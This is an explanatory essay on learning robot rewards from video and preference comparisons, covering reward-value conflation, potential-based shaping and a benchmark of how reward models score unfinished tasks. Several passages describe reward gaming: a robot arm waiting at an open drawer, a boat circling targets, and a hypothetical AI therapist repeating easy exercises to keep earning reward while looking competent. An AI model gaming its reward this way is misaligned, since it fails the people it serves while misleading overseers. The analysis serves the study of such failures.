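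The constant in Theorem 2 raises the same problem. Marklund and colleagues can ignore it because their robot runs forever and they judge it by its average reward, which the constant changes by the same amount for every policy. The tea-making task ends, so the constant affects whether the arm gets more reward by finishing or by continuing.

Marklund and Van Roy raise a different objection, that the advantage depends on the viewer's beliefs. If she thinks the spoon is in the drawer when it is in the dishwasher, she will prefer the clip in which the arm opens the drawer. A learner that has the spoon's true location, and is built on the assumption that she knows it too, can account for her choice only by assigning reward to open drawers. In their example, the viewer wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, and the learner wrongly infers a large reward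 for moving left.

### From human choices to video

These theorems are about people choosing between clips, and no one makes such choices when a network learns from elapsed time. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't prove that a progress model learns value. Whether its score resembles value depends on the labels.

VIP's distance score is a value by design. In Rank2Reward, the difference between two frames' scores reflects how easily the network can tell which came later, not how much reward lies ahead, because the later frame is always the correct choice. This is true even though Rank2Reward looks closer to the theorem, since its formula for which frame came later has the same form as the choice formula above.

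Among the newer methods, comparisons between whole attempts, like those in Robometer's training data, are the nearest match. If a label favours one unfinished attempt because it got closer to the tea, the label reflects the value of that attempt's last state, meaning the reward expected to follow it. But these attempts run for many steps, so one would expect a mixture of reward and value even if all the other assumptions held.

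The general ambiguity carries over more easily to a network trained on video clips, because the network has less information than the learner Cao and colleagues study. That learner is given the exact probability of every action and its consequences, and it still can't separate reward from value. The same literature also shows when a learner can recover the reward, but those results don't automatically carry over, because they depend on information that video may not contain.

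### What would tell the goals apart

The simplest remedy is to keep recording. If the person takes the spoon out and stirs her tea, opening the drawer looks much more like a means. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which recordings of limited length determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, the possible routes through the task must be varied enough, and the learner must know the person's action probabilities at every step and the value of the final state. If the outcome of every action is certain, and the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, recordings of d + 1 steps are long enough. Making tea takes four steps, so recordings of five steps would be enough.

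A short clip does not show how much its final state is worth. If a learner assumes that nothing follows the open drawer, it gives the last frame a worth of 0 and credits the full 2.2 to opening the drawer. If it assumes a worth of 2.44 instead, it gives that action no credit. With the whole recording, it is safer to assume that nothing important follows the last frame, though this is not strictly true, since people stir tea in order to drink it.

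Recordings of the same person in different kitchens can help even if they are all short. If the spoon is already on the counter, someone who only wants a spoon won't open the drawer, but someone who likes open drawers still will. Different kitchens could also help show why she shuts the drawer afterwards. If she shuts drawers she could never bump into, a taste for tidiness becomes a more likely explanation than avoiding a bump.

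Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The person must have the same reward in both, and the environments must differ enough in what her actions lead to or in how heavily she discounts the future. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of probabilities for moving from one state to another in the two environments. Stack the following rows for all actions into one matrix:

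[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

Here I is the identity matrix. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of its independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The unknowns are two value functions with |S| entries each, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The tea task has five states, so the required rank is 9.

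This result requires the learner to know how both kitchens respond to every action, and the person to behave near-optimally in both, with a known amount of randomness. The kitchens must also share a description of the states, so that "drawer open" means the same thing in each. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments barely differ, small errors in the observed behaviour lead to large errors in the estimated reward.

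Some ambiguities remain however many kitchens the person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can't be identified if some part of the state changes on its own, unaffected by the person's actions or by anything else in the state. For example, the room may get darker in the evening whatever she does. She might like bright rooms, but her choices would never show it. Missing this preference wouldn't matter for a robot that can't affect the light either, but it could matter for one that can reach the switch. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give conditions under which a reward that fits two environments produces the right behaviour in a third, even if it isn't the true reward. They also examine limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features, which makes identification easier, but only if the features include what the person cares about.

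A learner can find out more about a reward by choosing the environments in which it observes behaviour than by relying on existing videos. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to choose how the environment responds to actions can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. A learner limited to existing videos can't make these choices, so it depends on the videos happening to include informative situations, such as a kitchen where the spoon is already on the counter and doesn't need to be fetched.

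One could also ask the person what she was doing and why. "I'm getting a spoon for my tea" settles most of the question about the drawer. This works if she answers truthfully, knows her own reasons and mentions all of them. She may well leave out that she also likes a tidy kitchen. An annotator who watches the clip later can only guess at her purpose, because the annotator has the same ambiguous evidence as the reward model.

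From comparisons between clips, the learner can fit two functions instead of one: a reward r for what happens during the clip and a value V for what the viewer expects after it. Marklund and Van Roy propose this method and prove that r then captures the viewer's goals even if her beliefs are wrong. For example, if she mistakenly thinks the spoon is in the drawer, the error affects V but not r.

The proof rests on two axioms about the person comparing clips. First, a reward function must be able to express her preferences between complete futures, which here go on forever. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She must imagine these futures using one fixed picture of how the world works and how the robot will act, in which the effects of any single clip eventually fade. The method also works if she counts only the reward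 received, because V can then be zero everywhere. But if she judges clips by advantage and has false beliefs about the environment, it can fail like the other methods.

The choice of clips still matters. Fitting two functions wouldn't help with the one-step comparisons in Theorem 2. Both clips start in the same state, so its reward cancels and the choices give no information about r. In their experiment, Marklund and Van Roy used three-step clips of a robot on a five-by-five grid. They simulated two viewers who both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both. Even with only 25 states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needed more comparisons when the viewers' values were larger relative to the rewards.

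Pairs of clips that end in the same state made learning faster, because V is the same for both clips and cancels out. A laboratory could show two equally long clips that both end with the spoon in the gripper and the drawer shut. In one, the drawer stands open for most of the clip, and in the other the arm shuts it quickly. If a viewer has no preference between them, the viewer wanted the spoon and did not value the open drawer for itself.

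## How the way a progress score is paid decides whether the robot finishes

Suppose the laboratory has avoided the mistakes described so far, and its reward model accurately estimates how far the task has advanced. The laboratory still has to turn that estimate into a reward. It could give the arm the whole score at every step, or reward it only when the score changes. The rule it chooses determines whether the arm finishes the task or gets more reward by stopping at the open drawer.

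### Four ways to pay the same score

In a shorter task than making tea, the arm has to fetch a spoon from a drawer and put it beside the cup. The score is 0 while the drawer is shut, 0.5 once it is open, and 1 when the spoon is beside the cup. The attempt ends on delivery, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The arm has just opened the drawer. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume it can either deliver the spoon in one step or wait where it is forever.

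| What the laboratory pays at each step | Total for waiting | Total for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 50 | 1 |
| The change in score | 0 | 0.5 |
| The score minus 1 | −50 | 0 |
| The discounted change in score, counting the end as 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Giving the arm its progress score as reward at every step wrongly treats value as reward. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.99, and so on, which adds up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Delivering gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so the arm gets more from three steps of waiting. With a known limit of 200 steps, its best plan would be to wait for 199 and deliver on the last, so the spoon would arrive as late as possible.

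This reward is harmless if the attempt continues after delivery and the laboratory keeps giving 1 per step for the delivered spoon. Delivering then earns a total of 100, twice as much as waiting. The problem arises when the reward accumulates over time but stops once the robot succeeds.

If the reward is the change in score, the arm gets nothing for standing still, so it delivers. Subtracting 1 from the score also works here, because each step of waiting then gives a reward of −0.5. VIP's distance score has the same pattern, with zero at the goal and negative numbers everywhere else. But negative rewards favor ending the attempt, even by failing. Suppose delivery takes ten more steps of work at the open drawer, for a total reward of −4.8. If the arm can instead pull the drawer off its rails, so that the score drops to 0 and an operator stops the attempt, it gets a better total of −1.

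The last row is *potential-based shaping*. At each step the laboratory gives a reward of 0.99 times the new score minus the old score. Waiting therefore earns −0.005 per step, or −0.5 over an endless wait. Delivering earns −0.5 at once, because the end counts as 0. The two totals are equal by design, so the robot's choice depends on a separate task reward. If the laboratory adds 1 for a delivered spoon, delivering earns 0.5 and waiting still earns −0.5.

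The end counts as 0, even though the delivered spoon scores 1, because every other score is added when the arm reaches a state and subtracted on the next step, and after the end there is no next step. If the final score stayed in the formula, delivering the spoon would give 0.49 instead of −0.5, a hidden success bonus of 0.99. That bonus would do no harm here, but an attempt that ran out of time at the open drawer would get a bonus too.

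Now suppose the model learned from clips that end at an open drawer. Its score peaks at 1 when the drawer is open and is only 0.6 when the spoon is delivered.

| What the laboratory pays at each step | Total for waiting | Total for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 100 | 0.6 |
| The change in score | 0 | −0.4 |
| The score minus 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| The discounted change in score, counting the end as 0 | −1 | −1 |

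None of the four makes delivery the better choice. Leaving the final score in the shaping formula gives −0.41 for delivering and −1 for waiting, but only because delivering ends the attempt early. If every attempt runs for 200 steps whatever the arm does, the same formula gives −0.87 for staying at the drawer and −0.92 for delivering the spoon and leaving it in place.

Changing how the score is converted into reward can therefore fix the mistake of using value as reward, but it can't fix a score that peaks in the wrong place, because that score no longer contains the information that delivery is better. That information has to come from another source, such as a separate reward for delivery. With shaping and a delivery reward of 1, delivering is worth 0 and waiting is worth −1, so delivering is the better choice even though the score is wrong. If the arm instead received the full score as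 reward at every step, adding the same delivery reward wouldn't change its choice, since waiting would be worth 100 and delivering only 1.6.

### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers met this problem with hand-written rewards before anyone learned rewards from video. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a similar fault in a boat-racing game. As Marklund and colleagues recount, the boat earned reward for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same ones repeatedly without completing the lap.

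*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the bicycle to a row of positions. Every move subtracts 1 from the score, a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. There is no discounting, so a cyclist who repeats the pair often enough collects more than 100. If the step back also subtracts the 3, the pair totals −2, which is the penalty for two moves.

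Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this repair. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, and add the following to the task reward for a move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the same policies are optimal whether or not F is added. They also prove that any bonus without this form that depends on states and actions will change the best policy in some environment. A developer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely.

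One can see why by adding up the shaping terms over an attempt of T steps, writing Φₜ for the potential after step t:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The arm gains γᵗΦₜ on reaching each state between the first and the last, then loses the same amount on the next step, even if it stays put. Only −Φ₀, which was fixed before the arm acted, and γᵀΦ_T remain in the total. The γᵀΦ_T term approaches 0 if the attempt goes on forever and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the potential of the end state must be 0 for that term to vanish.

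Klassen lists stricter conditions for problems without discounting. The problem must have an end state that the robot can't leave and where it earns no more reward, every policy must eventually reach that state, and the state's potential must be 0.

The same cancellation applies from any point in the attempt onwards. If Q(s, a) is the total the arm can expect after taking action a in state s, then with shaping it becomes

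Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy the arm follows afterwards, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

Cao and colleagues' result on inferring goals from behaviour rests on the same fact. The arbitrary function v in their formula enters the reward as a shaping term with Φ = −v. Because such a term doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, an observer can't detect it in what a person does, and a developer can add one without changing what the robot should do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by working out all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

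Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be V*, the value under the best policy. If the task reward is 1 for delivery, the open drawer has a value of 1 and the end state has a value of 0. With these values as the potential, delivering gives a reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while a step of waiting gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The penalty is immediate, so the arm can learn that waiting is a mistake without finding out what would have happened later. This shaped reward is the optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues studied. A score that estimates value is therefore about the best choice for a potential, even though it is about the worst choice for a reward given at every step.

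Subgoals can go into a potential too. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential was

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The agent gets an immediate payment for each flag, as a developer hoping to speed up learning would want, but it can't profit from going round in circles between them.

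The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. A poor potential can make the arm explore in the wrong places for a long time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that this kind of shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with the usual bonuses, but was much less sensitive to their size. This is what the theorem suggests, because a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and so leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a tenfold bonus for an open drawer can outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

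### Shaping with a learned score

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to a score learned from video. People mark the boundaries between subtasks in each recording, and the method spreads progress labels from 0 to 1 across the segments. The model then compares two moments and predicts the change between them, as a fraction of the distance still to go if the change is forward, or of the distance already covered if it is backward. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 is therefore a change of 0.5, since it covers half of what remained. This keeps the running score between 0 and 1 however many predictions the system chains together. Some training pairs show almost no progress and are labelled 0, which should help the model recognise an arm that is only waiting.

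Tan and colleagues warn against paying the plain change in this score. They call the danger the "semantic trap", meaning that the robot settles in a state with a high score instead of completing the task. Their argument starts from the discounted total of the changes, which over an endless attempt is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

Since the starting score is fixed, a robot that maximises this total also maximises the discounted sum of its scores. This looks like the first reward rule in the table, which made waiting worth 50 times as much as delivering.

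But in the table, rewarding the plain change led the arm to deliver, and the formula gives the same result. It sums over all future steps, so a delivered spoon counts as 1 at every later step. Delivering comes to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and waiting to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The trap therefore doesn't exist if the score is sound and delivery is certain. Tan and colleagues conclude more broadly that the robot will stagnate, but elsewhere they describe it as preferring a safe state to a risky route to completion, and their conclusion depends on that risk.

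For example, suppose that the arm delivers the spoon in 40% of attempts and otherwise drops it behind the cabinet, out of reach, which leaves the score at 0 for good. Under the plain change, trying is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 and waiting is worth 0, so the arm waits, although anyone who wants the spoon would rather it tried. With shaping and a separate reward of 1 for delivery, trying is worth −0.1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so the arm tries. The plain change makes the arm wait only if the arm can't undo the failure. If a failed attempt merely shuts the drawer and the arm can open it again, trying is worth about 0.39 under the plain change, even if only one attempt in ten succeeds.

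Robo-Dopamine's own reward has the form of the theorem:

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r_gold is the task reward, 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. So that no one has to watch every attempt, Tan and colleagues have the system declare the task complete once the score reaches 0.95. Both r_gold and the shaping term therefore come from the same model. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the best policy for r_gold, but this protects against the score's mistakes only if r_gold has a different source. If an open drawer scored 0.95 and a delivered spoon scored 0.6, the system would give the task reward for opening the drawer and nothing for delivering the spoon.

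The score also depends partly on earlier frames, because the system builds one of its estimates by adding up changes. The theorem strictly covers only functions of the current state, but the sum still cancels as long as the system assigns one score to each moment and uses that same score when the arm arrives and when it leaves.

On eight real tasks, including inserting parts, completing a circuit and folding, policies trained with the shaped reward succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end and 9.8% for imitation of 50 demonstrations. The end-reward baseline also used a different training method, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference. In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but training with the shaped reward took 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final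 level. This is roughly what one would expect if shaping speeds up learning without changing the goal.

A test on three of the real tasks bears more directly on how progress is rewarded. When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant shaping from the full system, success fell from 85.0% of attempts to 41.3%, a larger loss than from any other part they removed. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there, which is consistent with the trap. But the success rates are averages over the three tasks and don't separate stalled attempts from other failures, such as spoons dropped behind the cabinet. The drop shows that how progress was rewarded mattered a great deal in this system, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism was the one in the proof.

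Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, also turn a progress score into a potential. They train their model in much the same way as PROGRESSOR, and the reward is the discounted change in the model's predicted progress. They cite the shaping theorem as a guarantee that this doesn't alter the best policy, but their training procedure has no separate task reward. The theorem therefore applies to a task reward of 0 everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, including the one that waits at the drawer.

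In practice, such a reward can still teach the task if the final score stays in the sum at the end of an attempt, because the robot then gains by finishing in a high-scoring state. If the score is sound, the spoon has been delivered in that state. But the preference for that state comes entirely from the score, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the right behavior if the score is wrong.

ProgAgent's reward model also keeps learning while the policy trains. This training lowers its predictions on the robot's own attempts, so that unfamiliar scenes don't get high scores by accident. Because the model changes, the amount added to the reward when the robot enters a state could differ from the amount subtracted when it leaves. ProgAgent avoids this within each batch of attempts by scoring the whole batch with one version of the model.

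In simulation, after learning the tasks one after another, ProgAgent succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at pressing a button, 73.5% at opening a door and 72.6% at closing a window, compared with 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7% for Rank2Reward. These figures don't isolate the effect of shaping, because ProgAgent also has mechanisms for remembering earlier tasks that Rank2Reward lacks, and the paper doesn't test another way of turning the same progress score into reward. A non-visual method built for learning tasks in sequence came within about four percentage points of ProgAgent on all three tasks. The abstract mentions real-robot trials, but the experiments in the body are all simulated.

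### How small an error is enough

So far the laboratory has used the entire progress score as the arm's reward. A learned reward may be mostly right but contain a little value, for instance because the people who compared clips took future success into account. Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how little value is enough to cause problems.

The robot spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at the subgoal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the final goal, where the reward is a large number M. From the final goal it returns to the common state. The robot runs forever, and its performance is its average reward per step.

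Let M be 20 and ε be 1/30. An average round takes 30 steps in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the final goal. The robot earns 20 − 1 = 19 in these 32 steps, or about 0.59 per step, the highest average possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the subgoal, where it is 1 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, a full round earns 21 in 32 steps, or about 0.66 per step, while staying at the subgoal earns 1 per step, so the robot stays there. Its true reward then averages −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment.

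The reward at the final goal is still 20 times as large as at the subgoal, but the robot can reach the final goal at most once in 32 steps, while it can stay at the subgoal the whole time. If leaving the common state were twice as likely (ε = 1/15), a round would take 17 steps and earn about 1.24 per step, and the robot would finish. The result depends as much on how long the robot takes to get back to the goal as on the size of the error.

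Another measure of the error is the degree of conflation, β, which is the share of value in the mixture of reward and value. When ε is 1/30 and the common state's value is set to 0, the subgoal has a value of 17.8 and the final goal has a value of 19.4. These values are almost equal because a robot at the subgoal is one step from the payoff, so a mixture with only about 9% value makes staying at the subgoal the best policy.

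Theorem 1 generalises this calculation within the three-state environment. If the learned reward's degree of conflation is at least some fixed positive amount, however small, for all M and ε, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1. A larger prize doesn't help, because it raises the value of the subgoal along with the reward at the end.

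Theorem 3 covers the fully conflated reward that Theorem 2 derives from single-step comparisons, and it no longer needs extreme numbers. The robot ends up with the worst average for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

When ε is 1/30, any final reward above about 1.04 satisfies this condition, so the learned reward stops the robot from doing the task even when the task is barely worth doing.

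Shaping would remove the problem here as well. Suppose the laboratory gives the robot the true reward plus the change in value from one step to the next. The changes in a complete round add up to zero, since the robot ends where it started, and staying at the subgoal produces no change. The averages are therefore 0.59 for finishing and −1 for staying again, so finishing is better. As before, this requires the true reward as a separate input, which a laboratory learning rewards from comparisons doesn't have.

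### Does rewarding subgoals make a robot work as a person would?

Marklund and colleagues offer this example against the defence that a robot rewarded for subgoals will work as a person would. One environment is enough to refute the claim that such rewards are always harmless, but not to show that the harm is common.

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. Some states have high reward but the robot can't visit them often, and others have high value and can be visited often but have reward well below average. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. They leave a general theorem based on these conditions to future work, but they expect the problem to arise in much more complex environments.

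If either condition fails, the defence can be right. If the robot can hold the finished state for as long as it can hold the subgoal, and the finished state scores higher, giving the score at every step leads it to finish. The robot may also finish if the subgoal is fleeting, such as a spoon passing over the edge of the drawer, because it cannot wait there. And if ε in the three-state example were 1/2, the same faulty reward would give 5.25 per step for a full round, compared with 1 for staying.

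Many household tasks have steps that leave a stable result and a success after which someone resets the scene. Fetching a spoon from a drawer is one example, if delivery ends the attempt. In such tasks, "as a person would" is ambiguous. A person moves on from an open drawer because it's no use to her until she takes the spoon. The learned reward may well record which states she passes through, but rewarding the robot for being in those states doesn't specify when it should leave them.

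Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer periods. An AI system that learned its reward from professional transcripts could earn reward each time the patient briefly resists. A cured patient no longer needs therapy and so brings no more reward. The system could therefore earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise than by moving on, while each session would still look like competent treatment.

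The provider would presumably notice and correct this behaviour, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the system might then settle on another subgoal. Similarly, in the kitchen, a laboratory that finds its arm waiting at the drawer could stop rewarding open drawers, and the arm might then wait with the spoon held above the cup.

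## What current reward models credit when tasks are left unfinished

The scores in those calculations were invented. To find out how real models score unfinished work, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots were running trained policies, so nobody staged their failures. The researchers tested 27 models on the videos: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Jev 1.14, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. They did not train any policy on the scores, so the results concern only the reward models.

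### How the benchmark measures progress

For each task, the researchers wrote down what the instruction requires and how long each requirement keeps its credit. Placing a book on a shelf loses its credit if the book falls off, whereas an action the robot only has to perform once keeps its credit. Annotators went through the videos frame by frame and marked when the robot met a requirement, failed at it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a reference score from 0 to 1 for every moment.

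Liang and colleagues also gathered four sets of cases that ordinary test videos rarely contain or don't label. In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as sweeping a rag across a table without removing the stain. In the second, it handles an object well but puts it in the wrong place. In the third, it achieves something and later undoes it, for example by knocking over the shelf it has just filled. In the fourth, the decisive moment is hidden from the camera.

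The general-purpose models received two kinds of query. A *sequence* query contained one frame per second from the whole video, and the model returned a completion score for each frame. A *pair* query contained two neighbouring frames, and the model indicated only whether the later one was closer to the goal.

### A finished step inside an unfinished task

Liang and colleagues compared 322 pairs in which the same moment of a robot's attempt is scored under two instructions. The robot has completed the narrower instruction, which may cover only one of several objects, but not the full one, for which the median reference score is 0.57. A sound reward model should therefore score the moment higher under the narrower instruction.

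| Model | Pairs in which the finished narrower task scored higher |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, sequence queries | 68–90% |
| SOLE-R1, which reasons in text before scoring | 45% |
| VLAC-Cut, trained on runs with failures and recoveries | 39% |
| Four versions of Robo-Dopamine | 29–38% |
| Large Reward Models (LRM-8B), progress output | 17%, with ties in another 47% |

The specialised models in the table usually scored a finished small task no higher than an unfinished large one. They did no better than a model that ignored the instruction and scored at random, which would score the small task higher in about half the pairs, or in fewer if it often gave both tasks the same score.

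The general-purpose models did much better, although in one pair out of ten even the best of them failed to give the narrower task more credit. Some of their lead may come from the prompt, which defined a score of 100 as the robot having met every requirement and included a warning against treating elapsed time as progress. *D&A* (2026) goes further by prompting the model to describe the fully finished scene before scoring, then check again whether the robot completed the task.

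Robo-Dopamine may have been at a disadvantage. It normally compares the scene with a picture of the goal and takes views from three cameras. Liang and colleagues gave it a blank goal picture and used the same camera view for all three inputs. The developers document this setup for the two newer versions, but their instructions for the older ones show three views and a goal picture. With a blank goal picture, the model has only the wording of the task to distinguish the end point of "put away the cup" from that of "clear the table". The 322 pairs also come from only 39 attempts, so a few awkward tasks could shift the percentages noticeably.

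A low figure in the table can come from an error in either of the two scores. If a model gives an open drawer 1.0 for both "open the drawer" and "make a cup of tea", it scores the first task correctly but has a misplaced peak on the second. If it gives the drawer 0.2 under both instructions, it undervalues the small task but is right about the tea.

A high figure doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because the model can pass each comparison by any margin. A model that scores the drawer 1.0 under its own instruction and 0.95 under the tea instruction passes, yet 0.95 is high enough for Robo-Dopamine's training system to treat the tea as made. None of the 12 other benchmarks that Liang and colleagues reviewed fully covers this kind of comparison.

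### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers usually measure *value-order correlation* (VOC) to check that a reward model scores later frames higher. VOC is the correlation between the model's scores and elapsed time, averaged over successful attempts.

Liang and colleagues included a control that scores each attempt using elapsed time instead of the video. Its VOC is 1.000, higher than that of any real model. It also gives every attempt the same final score, whether the robot finished the task or did nothing.

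To test whether scores can go down, the researchers looked at each one-second step in which the reference score changed and checked whether the model's score moved in the same direction. There were 17,381 such steps, of which 1,702 were falls. They summarised performance on the falls with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Of the falls that RoboReward-4B predicted, 20.9% were real (precision 0.209), and it predicted 4.4% of the real falls (recall 0.044), for an F1 of 0.072. Its VOC was 0.807.

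The table below shows these figures with two others. *Endpoint ranking* measures how well final scores put the attempts at a task in the right order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The last column gives false credit on 34 failed attempts in which the robot either moved without effect or broke a condition of the task. A failed attempt receives false credit if it scores at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task.

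| Model | VOC | Endpoint ranking | F1 on falls | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 12% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 | 3% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 9% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 | not reported |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 50% |
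| Robo-Dopamine-3B | 0.324 | 0.113 | 0.202 | 56% |

These figures are for one camera view, and for sequence queries with the two general-purpose models. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best F1 in the table, but it missed about three quarters of the falls. Pair queries raised the share it caught from 24% to 36% but lowered its precision from 0.74 to 0.33. Extra cameras helped some specialised models. For example, the newer 4B version of Robo-Dopamine reached an F1 of 0.316 with several views, up from 0.242 with one. Larger versions of the same model scored about the same as smaller ones.

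RoboReward's F1 is low partly because it has only five grades. They are so coarse that its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps, and the test counts an unchanged score as a miss. Most specialised models instead reported drops in progress that never happened. The median one predicted a drop on a quarter of the steps in which the robot was making progress.

The labels may also exaggerate how often the models are wrong. About half of the 1,702 falls occur because the labelling program gives temporary credit during an attempt at some part of the task and removes it when the attempt fails. A model that gave no credit until the book was on the shelf would miss both the rise and the fall, though a developer might well prefer its scores.

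The direction test has a more serious gap with stalling. It skips every step in which the reference score stays flat, so it doesn't penalise a model whose score keeps rising while a robot arm stays still at an open drawer.

In 131 attempts, the robot either lost progress along the way or ended with the task unfinished. For 17 of the 27 models, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the reference on most of these attempts. Robometer's score did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. The difference between the two correlations was usually small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every model. Still, the result lends some support to the concern that a model trained on successful recordings partly learns to estimate how long a video has been running.

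### Failures that look like progress

Some unfinished tasks are harder to recognise than others. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket. The reference score returns to zero, but Claude Opus 5.5's score continues to full completion. In another, the robot makes the motions of watering a plant but doesn't water it, and the scores of most models shown stay the same or rise.

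The general-purpose models detected dropped objects well above their usual rate of predicting a fall, but hardly responded to misplaced ones. With sequence queries, they detected between 0 and 6% of the 54 falls that followed a wrong placement. Specialised models did somewhat better, though none detected more than half. A viewer who doesn't know the task can still see that dropping a cup is a setback, but would mistake a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf for a success.

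The results for lost achievements were more encouraging. Robometer detected 55% of these falls and the newer 8B version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%, both far above their usual rate of predicting a fall. VLAC-Cut, which had the best F1 of any specialised model with one camera, detected only 15%, and RoboReward detected none. These figures rest on 66 falls in seven attempts. In one attempt, the robot knocks a shelf over after putting two books back. Scores from five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted for it dropped almost to zero, but those from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, another specialised model, ended higher than before the shelf fell.

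So far, ProcVLM hasn't benefited much from writing out the remaining steps before scoring, although this should guard against crediting a subgoal as the whole task. Of 33 attempts that achieved nothing, ProcVLM gave 58% a score at or above the median for completed attempts, compared with 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol. ProcVLM also predicted that progress fell on about a third of the steps in which the robot was advancing.

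Sometimes the camera doesn't show the outcome. In one task, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores the finished task 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faces the drawer front and misses the placement. None of the 27 models had the option to answer that it couldn't tell.

### What human judges penalise

A robot can reach the requested end state and still do the job badly. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run different policies on the same task. The evaluators scored each attempt from 0 to 100, chose the better of two and explained why. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model to score each frame. GVL used GPT-5, which is no longer a current model.

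Tian and colleagues measured how often reward models ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The rankings matched in 72–77% of pairs when the task was to pick something up and place it. The match rate fell to the low or mid 60s when the robot had to pour or turn an object, and to 52–62% when it had to use a tool.

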